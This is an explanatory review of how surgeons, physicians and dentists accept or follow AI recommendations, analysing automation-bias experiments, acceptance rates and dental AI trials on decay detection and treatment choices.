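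Recording review times would also help, and it is easy to do. In *A User-Friendly Software for Automated Knowledge-Based Virtual Surgical Planning in Mandibular Reconstruction*, three surgeons took an average of 5.4 minutes to appraise and refine automatic proposals for rebuilding the lower jaw in 21 test cases. Spending five minutes doesn't prove that a surgeon checked the right parts of a plan, but an approval after ten seconds probably wouldn't be a full review.

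To detect corrections that surgeons postpone until the operation, a hospital needs to keep the software's plan, the surgeon's edited plan and a record of what happened in surgery. Herkner, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions*, did this for 103 patients who received screws in the spine. They archived the automatic plan before anyone edited it, saved the edited plan separately and took the implanted sizes from hospital records. The software's screws were on average 0.75 mm thinner than the implanted ones. The surgeons changed the sizes during planning, not in response to how the bone felt, so these were not postponed corrections. The changes may not have corrected errors either, because the software may have left a larger safety margin while the surgeons wanted a firmer grip in weak bone. Hospitals therefore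 also need to record why surgeons change a plan.

Hospitals also have to decide in advance what counts as a change. *B-onic Platform*, an evaluation of patient-specific surgical planning at one centre, counted any documented departure from the checked plan that affected the guide's position, the path of a bone cut, the implant or the amount of tissue removed. Surgeons made such a change in 11 of 308 cases (3.6%). This figure isn't comparable with Lu's because the operations were different and it's unclear whether AI proposed the plans.

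*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of operations to remove part of a lung. The actual operation matched the plan in 97.3% of cases with AI-assisted 3D planning and 80.0% with two-dimensional CT, but patients' outcomes were largely similar. Fewer changes during surgery therefore don't necessarily mean better results for patients. A surgeon who knows the plan may also stick to it when another choice would have been just as good.

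### Surgeons who changed their minds about AI answers

Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, tested whether surgeons changed their ratings of AI answers after seeing an expert answer. Three senior surgeons wrote 15 invented but realistic cases with reference answers, and five other surgeons rated answers from five language models, all now outdated. The raters answered ten yes-or-no questions about each AI answer, on matters such as patient safety and whether it would help with the decision. They then saw the reference answer and could revise their ratings.

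The surgeons changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes, so they withdrew approval about three times as often as they granted it. On the five questions with the most weight, which included patient safety, the figures were 10.16% and 3.68%.

In one case, the surgeon was choosing a ring to reshape a leaking heart valve. The reference answer was 36–38 mm, but four of the five models recommended 30–32 mm, with supporting step-by-step reasoning. Another patient was deteriorating after a Fontan procedure, which sends blood from the body to the lungs without a pumping chamber, so circulation depends on having enough fluid in the veins. The reference answer was to give fluid, but GPT-4 recommended a drug that removes it, in an otherwise largely correct analysis. An error in a treatment plan can be similarly hard to spot when it is one bad value among a dozen reasonable ones.

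Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons accepted too much. The first ratings were more generous overall than the second, but the three-to-one ratio of yes-to-no changes to no-to-yes changes is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many ratings started as yes. If 75% did, the surgeons would have reversed about 10% of their yes ratings (7.57 out of 75) and about 10% of their no ratings (2.59 out of 25), so neither kind of rating would have been more likely to be wrong.

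The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards. Some may have changed a rating out of deference to the experts, although the researchers told them to keep to their own judgment. The researchers did not record what the surgeons would have done without the AI, and the surgeons were rating written answers to invented cases, not approving plans for patients.

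### What an acceptance rate can show

Let e be the share of plans with a serious error, c the share of sound plans that the reviewer changes anyway, and m the share of faulty plans that the reviewer misses. Then:

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × (1 − c) + e × m

Surgeons who review plans very differently can have the same acceptance rate. If 10% of plans are faulty and a surgeon catches them all and leaves the rest alone, the rate is 90%. If 2% are faulty and a surgeon misses every one but changes about 10% of the sound plans out of personal preference, the rate is also about 90%.

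An approval rate of 100% is a little more informative. The hip surgeon in Ningde changed none of the 95 plans, and so left every sound plan alone and approved any faulty ones. The rate doesn't show whether any were faulty. It is also an imprecise measure of the surgeon's habits, because a surgeon who changes 3% of plans in the long run would have about a 1 in 20 chance of changing none in a series of 95.

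Acceptance rates are more useful for comparing reviewers of the same plans, or one reviewer before and after a software update. If one dentist approves 99% of plans and a colleague approves 70% of similar ones, the practice has a reason to examine a sample from both, since either dentist could be making the mistakes.

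## How often do doctors follow wrong AI recommendations?

Experiments can measure how often doctors follow wrong AI recommendations, which acceptance rates don't show, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In most of these experiments, a doctor reads a case or an image, sees the diagnosis an AI suggests and gives an answer. This is simpler than approving a treatment plan with a dozen linked settings. The doctors worked on test cases, so their answers didn't affect anyone's care.

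The headline results run from 3% to about 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

### Three ways to count the same answers

The simplest measure is the share of cases doctors get right when the AI's advice is wrong. It needs only one answer per case, but it includes mistakes the doctors would have made without the AI. To exclude those, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often doctors abandon a correct answer after seeing it. They can also compare doctors' scores with correct and incorrect advice, often by giving each kind to a different group.

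Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to calculate all three from the same answers. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each physician answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could revise their own. With CORA, overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when CORA was wrong.

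| What to count | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when CORA was wrong | 31 of 92 | 34% |
| Correct first answers overturned, among those where CORA was wrong | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Correct first answers overturned, among all decisions | 23 of 736 | 3% |
| Accuracy with correct advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 577 of 644 minus 31 of 92 | 56 percentage points |

The 35% and the 3% describe nearly the same events, though in six of the 23 reversals the physician seems to have dropped a correct answer that CORA shared. The 3% is low mainly because CORA was right in seven cases out of eight, so the physicians seldom received wrong advice. It is a fair measure of the harm on these questions, but it doesn't apply to a dentist whose software is wrong more or less often than CORA. The 35% is more useful for that dentist because it shows how often doctors who had the right answer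 gave it up when the AI disagreed.

In the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, physicians were right 52% of the time before seeing its answer and 34% after. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, much less than the 34% score alone might suggest, because they had already been wrong in 44 of the cases.

The 56-point gap also exaggerates the effect of the advice. Even without advice, the physicians scored 21.3 points lower on the questions CORA got wrong than on the rest. Correct advice raised their scores by 16.1 points, and wrong advice lowered them by 18.5. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors at random, so that wrong advice falls on easy and hard cases alike.

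The physicians also sometimes failed to follow correct recommendations. In 171 cases their initial answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and in 61 of those (36%) their final answer was still wrong. Under-reliance on CORA therefore led to more wrong final answers than automation bias did.

Some researchers count any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did in a breast-imaging simulation with residents. By itself, this rule also counts wrong answers that residents would have given without the AI.

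In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians, and that researchers should look beyond trust, reliance and acceptance. The CORA results show part of the problem, because a physician who ignored every suggestion would have had a perfect record of resisting wrong advice but gained nothing from the correct advice.

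### Mammograms with the wrong label

The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

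When the AI's suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the very experienced. These groups had 11, 11 and 5 members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Weighted by group size, average accuracy with wrong suggestions was about 27%.

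The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these scores with readings done without AI. The 12 mammograms may have been harder than the other 28, just as the questions CORA got wrong were harder. But that is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the inexperienced radiologists would have had to score about 20% on one set and 80% on the other without being influenced by the advice.

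A wrong category isn't necessarily a missed cancer, though. The breast-imaging study with residents grouped categories 4 and 5 because they have similar consequences for the patient, but a radiologist in Cologne who chose 5 instead of 4 would presumably have counted as wrong. So the 19.8% overstates how often the patient's care would have changed.

Dratsch and colleagues measured how often radiologists followed the AI when it suggested too high a category (commission errors), and inexperienced radiologists did so most. Omission errors seem to be common as well. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those cancers less often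 and for less time, which suggests that many of them never examined the suspicious area properly, rather than weighing it and siding with the AI.

### Biased advice, with and without explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease were as causes. Participants judged two cases without AI, which provided the baseline that the mammography experiment lacked, and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

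Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. These figures give a rough break-even point. If p is the share of cases with biased advice, the AI neither helps nor harms on average when:

(1 − p) × 2.9 = p × 11.3

This gives p ≈ 20%. An AI whose advice was biased in one case out of ten would still have raised average accuracy slightly. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that clinicians would react to biased advice the same way if they saw it less often. Both assumptions may be wrong.

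Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular remedy by showing half of the clinicians image-based explanations with the AI's predictions. These explanations are meant to show which parts of the X-ray influenced the model, and regulators had recommended explanations to help users notice a model's errors. With them, the biased model still lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. The improvement of 2.3 points wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left accuracy about 4 points lower than with no AI.

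A highlighted area shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but the output can be wrong even if that part is the right one to examine. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the CORA study, when CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought the cited texts didn't support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a citation did. These numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have rated its citations more generously.

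Citations also helped physicians correct their own errors. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if the citations appeared to support it and 34% if they did not. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, describes the same mixed pattern across studies. Explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

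### Pathologists who met the AI halfway

Many clinical judgments are numerical, like the position of an implant, so a doctor can follow wrong advice partway. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

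The researchers measured how far the experts moved toward the AI. In its basic form, the measure is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates that a sample has 20% tumour cells, sees 40% from the AI and settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. The actual average was 0.51, on a version of the measure limited to values from 0 to 1. Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. A common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if 20% was right, changing it to 30% would send the sample for a test that may give a false negative.

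Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side. The experts' average error still fell with AI assistance, from about 14 percentage points to 12.

Like the 3% from the CORA study, the 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right. It also falls within the 6% to 11% range that an older review cited by Rosbach and colleagues found in other medical fields. But none of these figures measures how often experts yield when they are right and the AI is wrong. Some of the 38 reversals may not have been due to the AI, because an expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. A second round without AI would have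 shown how often that happens.

### Trained physicians and the objection to their trial

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 to test whether physicians trained in AI would resist its errors. They reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, alongside the usual resources. For one group, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

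The preprint covers 44 physicians, 22 in each group, although the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists an enrolment of 50. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, the drop on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

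Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same mistake in a colleague's note, in which case the trial would provide little evidence about automation.

The trial can't answer these questions because its comparison group had correct AI advice. The 14-point difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and nobody worked without AI or received the same errors from a person. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include physicians without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives their scores as 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, not a significant difference, although the model alone scored 92%. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who had errors in half of their recommendations scored 73.3%, almost the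 same as the 74% without GPT-4. The match may mean nothing, since the cases, scoring and physicians were different. But those physicians might have done about as well with no AI, and the trial had no group that could test this.

Other experiments provide some of the missing evidence. They show that AI advice changes what doctors conclude, sometimes for the worse. Jabbour's clinicians did worse with biased advice than with none, and so did the physicians who saw CORA's wrong answers. In a Japanese trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, one group diagnosed 16 written cases with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, and the other group had no list. A later analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found that the physicians with the list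 gave diagnoses from it more often than the physicians without it.

It is harder to say whether the same advice from a human would do as much damage. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and another study in which they moved about 45% of the way toward an algorithm's advice. The pathologists in their own study moved 51% of the way. These figures suggest that people may give extra weight to a machine's advice, but the studies involved different people and tasks, and pathologists have good reason to respect software that counts cells. A direct test would give doctors identical wrong advice and tell half of them that a senior colleague wrote it.

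The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the whole effect automation bias. The patient gets the wrong treatment either way, but the cause could change the remedy. If wrong suggestions mislead doctors whether or not they come from AI, teaching doctors to distrust AI may help less than changing when they see the suggestion.

### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might still learn to ignore a bad system after seeing its results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 participants who said they worked as doctors. The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient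 recovered.

The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, so they withheld the drug from many patients who would have benefited. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

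In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when it was zero.

The doctors' own choices limited the evidence they saw. A doctor who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients sees only three without the drug, too few to judge how the others would have done without it. But a shortage of untreated patients can't explain the doctors' error about patients with the other label in the second experiment. A typical doctor treated about 11 of them and left 19 untreated, saw similar recovery rates in both groups, and still thought the drug was moderately effective.

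Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had been tested, and medicine trains doctors to follow established classifications. The study doesn't show that they would ignore similar evidence about a disease they treat every week. On the other hand, they received 60 clear results within minutes, while a dentist may wait months or years to learn that an implant was badly placed.

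Clinicians seem to lose trust in an AI when they can check its output for themselves. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students X-rays of arms and hands, along with the AI's diagnosis and a map of the image areas it was based on. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, even though the researchers never told them the correct answers. Their lower trust did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, since the feedback did not improve accuracy when the AI was wrong.

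### Experience, training and time pressure

More experienced doctors usually follow wrong advice less. The very experienced radiologists in Cologne correctly rated more than twice as many wrongly labelled mammograms as the inexperienced ones did. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, on the scale from 0 to 1, experts with over 15 years of experience gave the AI's estimate about 0.18 less weight than those with under five years. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false alarms from an AI. The false alarms reduced the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

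That last result probably rests on three very experienced readers, and the five in Cologne still lost 37 percentage points. Senior clinicians follow wrong recommendations less often than junior ones, but they still follow some. The evidence is also mixed, as the scoping review found that experience had inconsistent effects on performance. It also found that clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, even though senior clinicians trusted AI less.

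Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to how much they rely on AI. The pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when they had its help relied on it more. Confidence rose overall with the AI's help, so a dentist's certainty after seeing an AI-proposed plan may come partly from having seen it.

Twenty hours of training didn't fully prevent the Pakistani physicians from following wrong AI recommendations. All of them had the training, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal on 72 physicians with AI training.

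In the pathology study, time pressure made experts' errors larger when they followed wrong advice, but it didn't make them follow it more often. The experts assessed half of the images against a 10-second countdown. They followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times in each condition, but their estimates in those cases were off by 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. They also gave the AI slightly more weight under the countdown (0.54 compared with 0.48). With only 19 cases in each condition, the study could easily have missed a difference in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also note that a countdown may not reproduce the time pressure of real clinical work. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case.

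### How far do test cases carry over to practice?

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a clinic would tolerate. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main mammography set, half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour's trial and half of the recommendations to the misled group in Pakistan. Doctors who noticed so many errors may have become more careful than usual, in which case the experiments underestimate how often doctors miss an error in software that is nearly always right. The mammography experiment imitates such software a little by starting with ten correct suggestions, but that is much less exposure than a year of use.

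Test sets also often contain a higher proportion of disease than doctors see in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this problem in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using a set in which half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. Radiologists in real screening programmes find about five or six cancers per 1,000 women. A reader who expects cancer in half of the images will probably search differently from one who expects it a few times a month.

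Other differences could lead doctors to follow wrong recommendations more often in experiments than in practice. A clinician with a real patient can ask questions, repeat a scan or call a colleague, and has stronger reasons to get the answer right than a doctor in an online study, who may click through it without much thought.

A low error rate limits the harm even if doctors miss most errors. Suppose again that 2 in 100 plans contain a serious error. If dentists missed 73% of these errors, the rate at which the radiologists in Cologne went wrong when given wrong advice, about 15 faulty plans in every 1,000 would go ahead. If only 1 in 1,000 plans contained a serious error, fewer than 1 in 1,000 would go ahead with one. This is only an illustration, because the 73% comes from a different task, but it shows why a clinic needs to know how often the planner makes errors as well as how often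 its reviewers miss them.

The best evidence from real care is more encouraging than the experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a Swedish screening trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists followed a wrong suggestion, but any such errors didn't cancel out the benefit.

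In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model during ordinary visits, the problem was often that they relied on it too little. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a minority of the model's responses didn't fit the local setting, and clinicians who saw them lost confidence in the tool and ignored many recommendations that would have helped their patients.

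## Do dentists over-trust AI, and does it change what they treat?

Researchers have run fewer of these experiments with dentists than with doctors. The dental experiments measure how well participants spot decay, bone loss or infection on X-rays, with or without the software's marks. In some, participants also say which treatment they would choose. No dentist in the trials described here was asked to approve a complete treatment plan, so the results are only indirect evidence about implant and aligner plans.

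### Wrong marks between the roots

Molars usually have two or three roots, and gum disease can destroy the bone where the roots divide. This damage, called a furcation defect, makes the tooth harder to keep and can be a reason for gum surgery.

*AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026, *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*) reports a randomised trial in which 60 dental faculty members and 62 students assessed X-rays of such teeth. Of these participants, 41 had no AI, 40 saw the AI's marks on the image, and 41 read its recommendations as text. Accuracy was 87.8% without AI, 84.0% with marks and 84.4% with text. The trial gives no sign that the AI helped, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The lower accuracy with AI could be due to chance, so "degrade" in the title is too strong.

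The averages also don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. On some difficult teeth, including the lower left second molar (tooth 18 in the American numbering), students who saw marks agreed significantly more with the AI's incorrect findings. Faculty who saw marks reported less confidence afterwards than the students did, perhaps because the marks conflicted with their own readings.

Tooth 18 was also the problem in an earlier study of the same task. Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*, asked 41 dental students in Houston about five molars on three X-rays. Twenty of them saw the AI's marks beside the original images. The AI was right about four teeth but wrong about tooth 18, where it marked a defect that three gum specialists had agreed was not there. Students with AI tended to agree with the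 mark, while those without it tended to report no defect. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any other tooth.

If the 2026 trial reused that X-ray, as the tooth number suggests, the two studies partly tested the same image, which makes them weaker evidence of over-trust than two independent studies would be.

The students may also have had a good reason to follow the AI, because Glick and colleagues told them it was right about 80% of the time. A student who expects to be right 60% of the time would do better overall by following it, but would be wrong about tooth 18. (The program may be less accurate on the teeth that students find hard.) Flat X-rays don't show furcation defects well, even to trained readers. In *A controlled study on the diagnostic accuracy of panoramic and peri-apical radiography*, which involved no AI, examiners' grades matched CBCT scans for only about 20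 of 60 defects. Grading a defect is harder than detecting one, but the result still makes it a little less certain that the specialists who agreed about tooth 18 were right.

### Trials in which dentists found more decay

Dentists look for decay between the back teeth on bitewings, small X-rays that show the crowns of the upper and lower teeth together. The main measures of their accuracy are sensitivity, the share of real lesions they find, and specificity, the share of healthy surfaces they correctly identify as healthy.

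In a randomised trial published in 2021 by Mertens and colleagues, dentists read bitewings with and without AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a systematic review, reports that sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% with AI, while specificity didn't change significantly. The dentists also chose invasive treatment more often with AI. The review describes a second trial, by Devlin and colleagues, with 23 dentists and 24 bitewings. In that trial, sensitivity rose from 44% to 76% with AI, but specificity fell from 96% to 85%, so the dentists raised almost four times as many false alarms on healthy surfaces.

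More invasive treatment isn't necessarily worse, because a dentist who finds a deep lesion should usually fill it. *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening* (Sahoo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a cost analysis of what appears to be the Mertens trial. The researchers used the dentists' decisions to simulate what happens to teeth over a lifetime. Teeth lasted 49 years on average and cost €330 to look after, with or without AI. Dentists using AI had found more decay, but their more invasive treatment cancelled out the benefit. These lifetime results were simulated rather than observed in patients.

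*Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* had a more encouraging result. Twelve junior and three senior dentists read 402 X-rays. With AI, sensitivity rose from 67% to 82% and specificity stayed at 97%. The dentists with AI found slightly more lesions than the software did alone (79%), so they can't simply have been copying its marks.

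### Trials in which dentists found less

A dark area around the tip of a root can be a sign of infection, and the usual treatment is to clean out and fill the root canal. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies* (2025), Pul, Tichy and colleagues asked 30 dentists in Germany and Turkey to look for these lesions on 50 panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in one image. Each dentist read about half of the X-rays with the AI program dentalXrai Pro and the rest without it. Two experts determined the correct answers from CBCT scans of the same patients, which are a better reference than most dental studies have.

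With AI, the dentists' overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.3%. They found the same share of lesions with and without it (46%), but their false alarms fell from 746 to 345. Without AI, more than half of the teeth they called diseased were healthy.

The dentists' treatment choices became slightly more cautious with AI. They chose to wait in 23.0% of cases with AI and 20.7% without it, and chose invasive treatment in 26.8% of cases with AI and 29.0% without it. This shift is borderline statistically significant. One of the paper's analyses puts it just inside the usual threshold, and two put it just outside or further away. The percentages may understate the change. They can't be percentages of all teeth, because the dentists judged more than 90% of teeth healthy. If they are percentages of the teeth the dentists called diseased, the number marked for invasive treatment fell by 30%, from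 about 420 to about 293, mainly because the dentists mistook fewer healthy teeth for diseased ones.

The effect varied with experience. With AI, dentists with up to 10 years in practice found more lesions (49%, up from 44%), while those with more than 15 years found fewer (41%, down from 51%). This is surprising because experience usually gave doctors some protection against wrong advice. The senior dentists may have dropped a correct suspicion when the software marked nothing, which would be an omission error. But there were only seven of them, and each dentist read a given X-ray just once, either with or without AI, so some may have had the harder X-rays with AI. One of the paper's four authors, Falk Schwendicke, co-founded the company that makes the software, although the paper states that the work was independent of the company.

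Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, found a similar pattern with a later version of the same program. Six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists in Amsterdam looked for early decay on 369 tooth surfaces, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with the program's marks. By itself, the program found only 55% of the lesions but correctly cleared 99% of the healthy surfaces. With its marks, the general dentists' results moved closer to the program's. Each missed about 12 more of the 152 lesions than when working alone, and raised about 11 fewer false alarms on the 217 healthy surfaces.

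Everyone did the AI round second, so the order of the rounds could explain some of the change. On the paper's main measure of accuracy, which also included how deep the readers judged each lesion to be, the students improved significantly, but the dentists and radiologists did not change significantly.

The readers were also more confident with AI, whether they were right or wrong. Among students and general dentists, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed, so their confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy. This makes it hard to interpret interviews like those in CareQuest's *Dental provider experiences with AI radiograph annotation*, where staff at five Minnesota clinics said AI marks made them more confident in their diagnoses.

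| Trial | Lesions found, without and with AI | Healthy sites correctly cleared, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Devlin, decay | 44%, 76% | 96%, 85% |
| Mertens, decay | 72%, 81% | no significant change |
| *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* | 67%, 82% | 97%, 97% |
| Pul and colleagues, root-tip lesions | 46%, 46% | 96%, 98% |
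| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues, general dentists, early decay | 72%, 64% | 92%, 97% |

AI therefore has no single effect on how much disease dentists find. Much seems to depend on the threshold the maker sets for showing a mark. Dentists in the trial in Sahoo's review used version 1.0.4 of dentalXrai Pro and found more decay, while the Amsterdam dentists used version 3.0.12.3 and found less. The X-rays and readers also differed, so the version may not be the cause. The program also has a high-sensitivity mode that dentists can switch on, so two practices with the same software could recommend quite different amounts of treatment.

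### From a correct finding to an unnecessary filling

Decay between two teeth starts in the enamel, the hard outer layer. Until the surface breaks down into a cavity, a dentist can often stop the decay with fluoride varnish, a sealant or resin infiltration, in which liquid resin soaks into the damaged enamel. The dentist can also monitor the decay for growth. A filling is harder to undo because it removes part of the tooth. It may also need replacing, and can lead over the years to a crown, a root canal treatment or an extraction.

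Even when software correctly marks early decay, the right treatment depends on how deep the decay goes. In an Amsterdam study, three experienced radiologists decided what they would do about every lesion in the test set. They would have monitored 87 of the 96 enamel lesions and filled two. Of the 52 lesions that had reached the outer part of the dentine, the softer layer under the enamel, they would have filled 35. The program outlined the decay but did not give its depth, so one of the experts had to add a stage to each mark before the researchers could compare it with the readers' answers.

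A dentist in a practice also has to decide whether each mark is decay that needs a filling. A dentist who assumes that every mark does will drill the premolar. A colleague who checks the X-ray afterwards will agree that there was decay, and the mark will count as a success in a test of the software. But if the decay would never have grown, the patient has a worse plan than if nobody had noticed it.

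Schwendicke, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Proximal Caries Detection*, modelled how much this choice matters. They simulated the back teeth of German patients from the age of 12. When they assumed that dentists would use resin infiltration on every early lesion they found, teeth lasted 64 years on average and cost €298 with AI, compared with 62 years and €322 without it. When they instead assumed that dentists would fill every lesion they found, including the early ones, teeth cost more and did not last as long with AI as without it.

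The model's inputs show why the result reversed. Out of 1,000 surfaces in low-risk patients, about 140 have a lesion within the enamel and about 830 are healthy. The model gives dentists working alone a sensitivity of 24% and a specificity of 97% for these lesions, and 68% and 86% with AI. The numbers of surfaces that dentists would treat are then:

without AI: 140 × 0.24 ≈ 34 real lesions, and 830 × 0.03 ≈ 25 healthy surfaces

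with AI: 140 × 0.68 ≈ 95 real lesions, and 830 × 0.14 ≈ 116 healthy surfaces

Using AI leads to about 60 more real lesions being detected, along with about 90 more false detections. Infiltrating a healthy surface with resin wastes some money and material, but drilling into it starts a series of repairs that the tooth would not have needed. The calculation assumes that dentists act on every detection. Schwendicke and colleagues acknowledge that dentists would also examine the tooth and consider the patient's risk of decay. That information would lead them to reject some of the false detections.

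### Who gains from more treatment?

A dentist paid per procedure earns more from a filling than from checking the tooth again in six months, and so has more reason to drill than one paid a salary or a fixed sum per patient. This incentive can influence honest dentists too, because early lesions are often ambiguous and a mark from the software can make the more profitable reading seem like the objective one.

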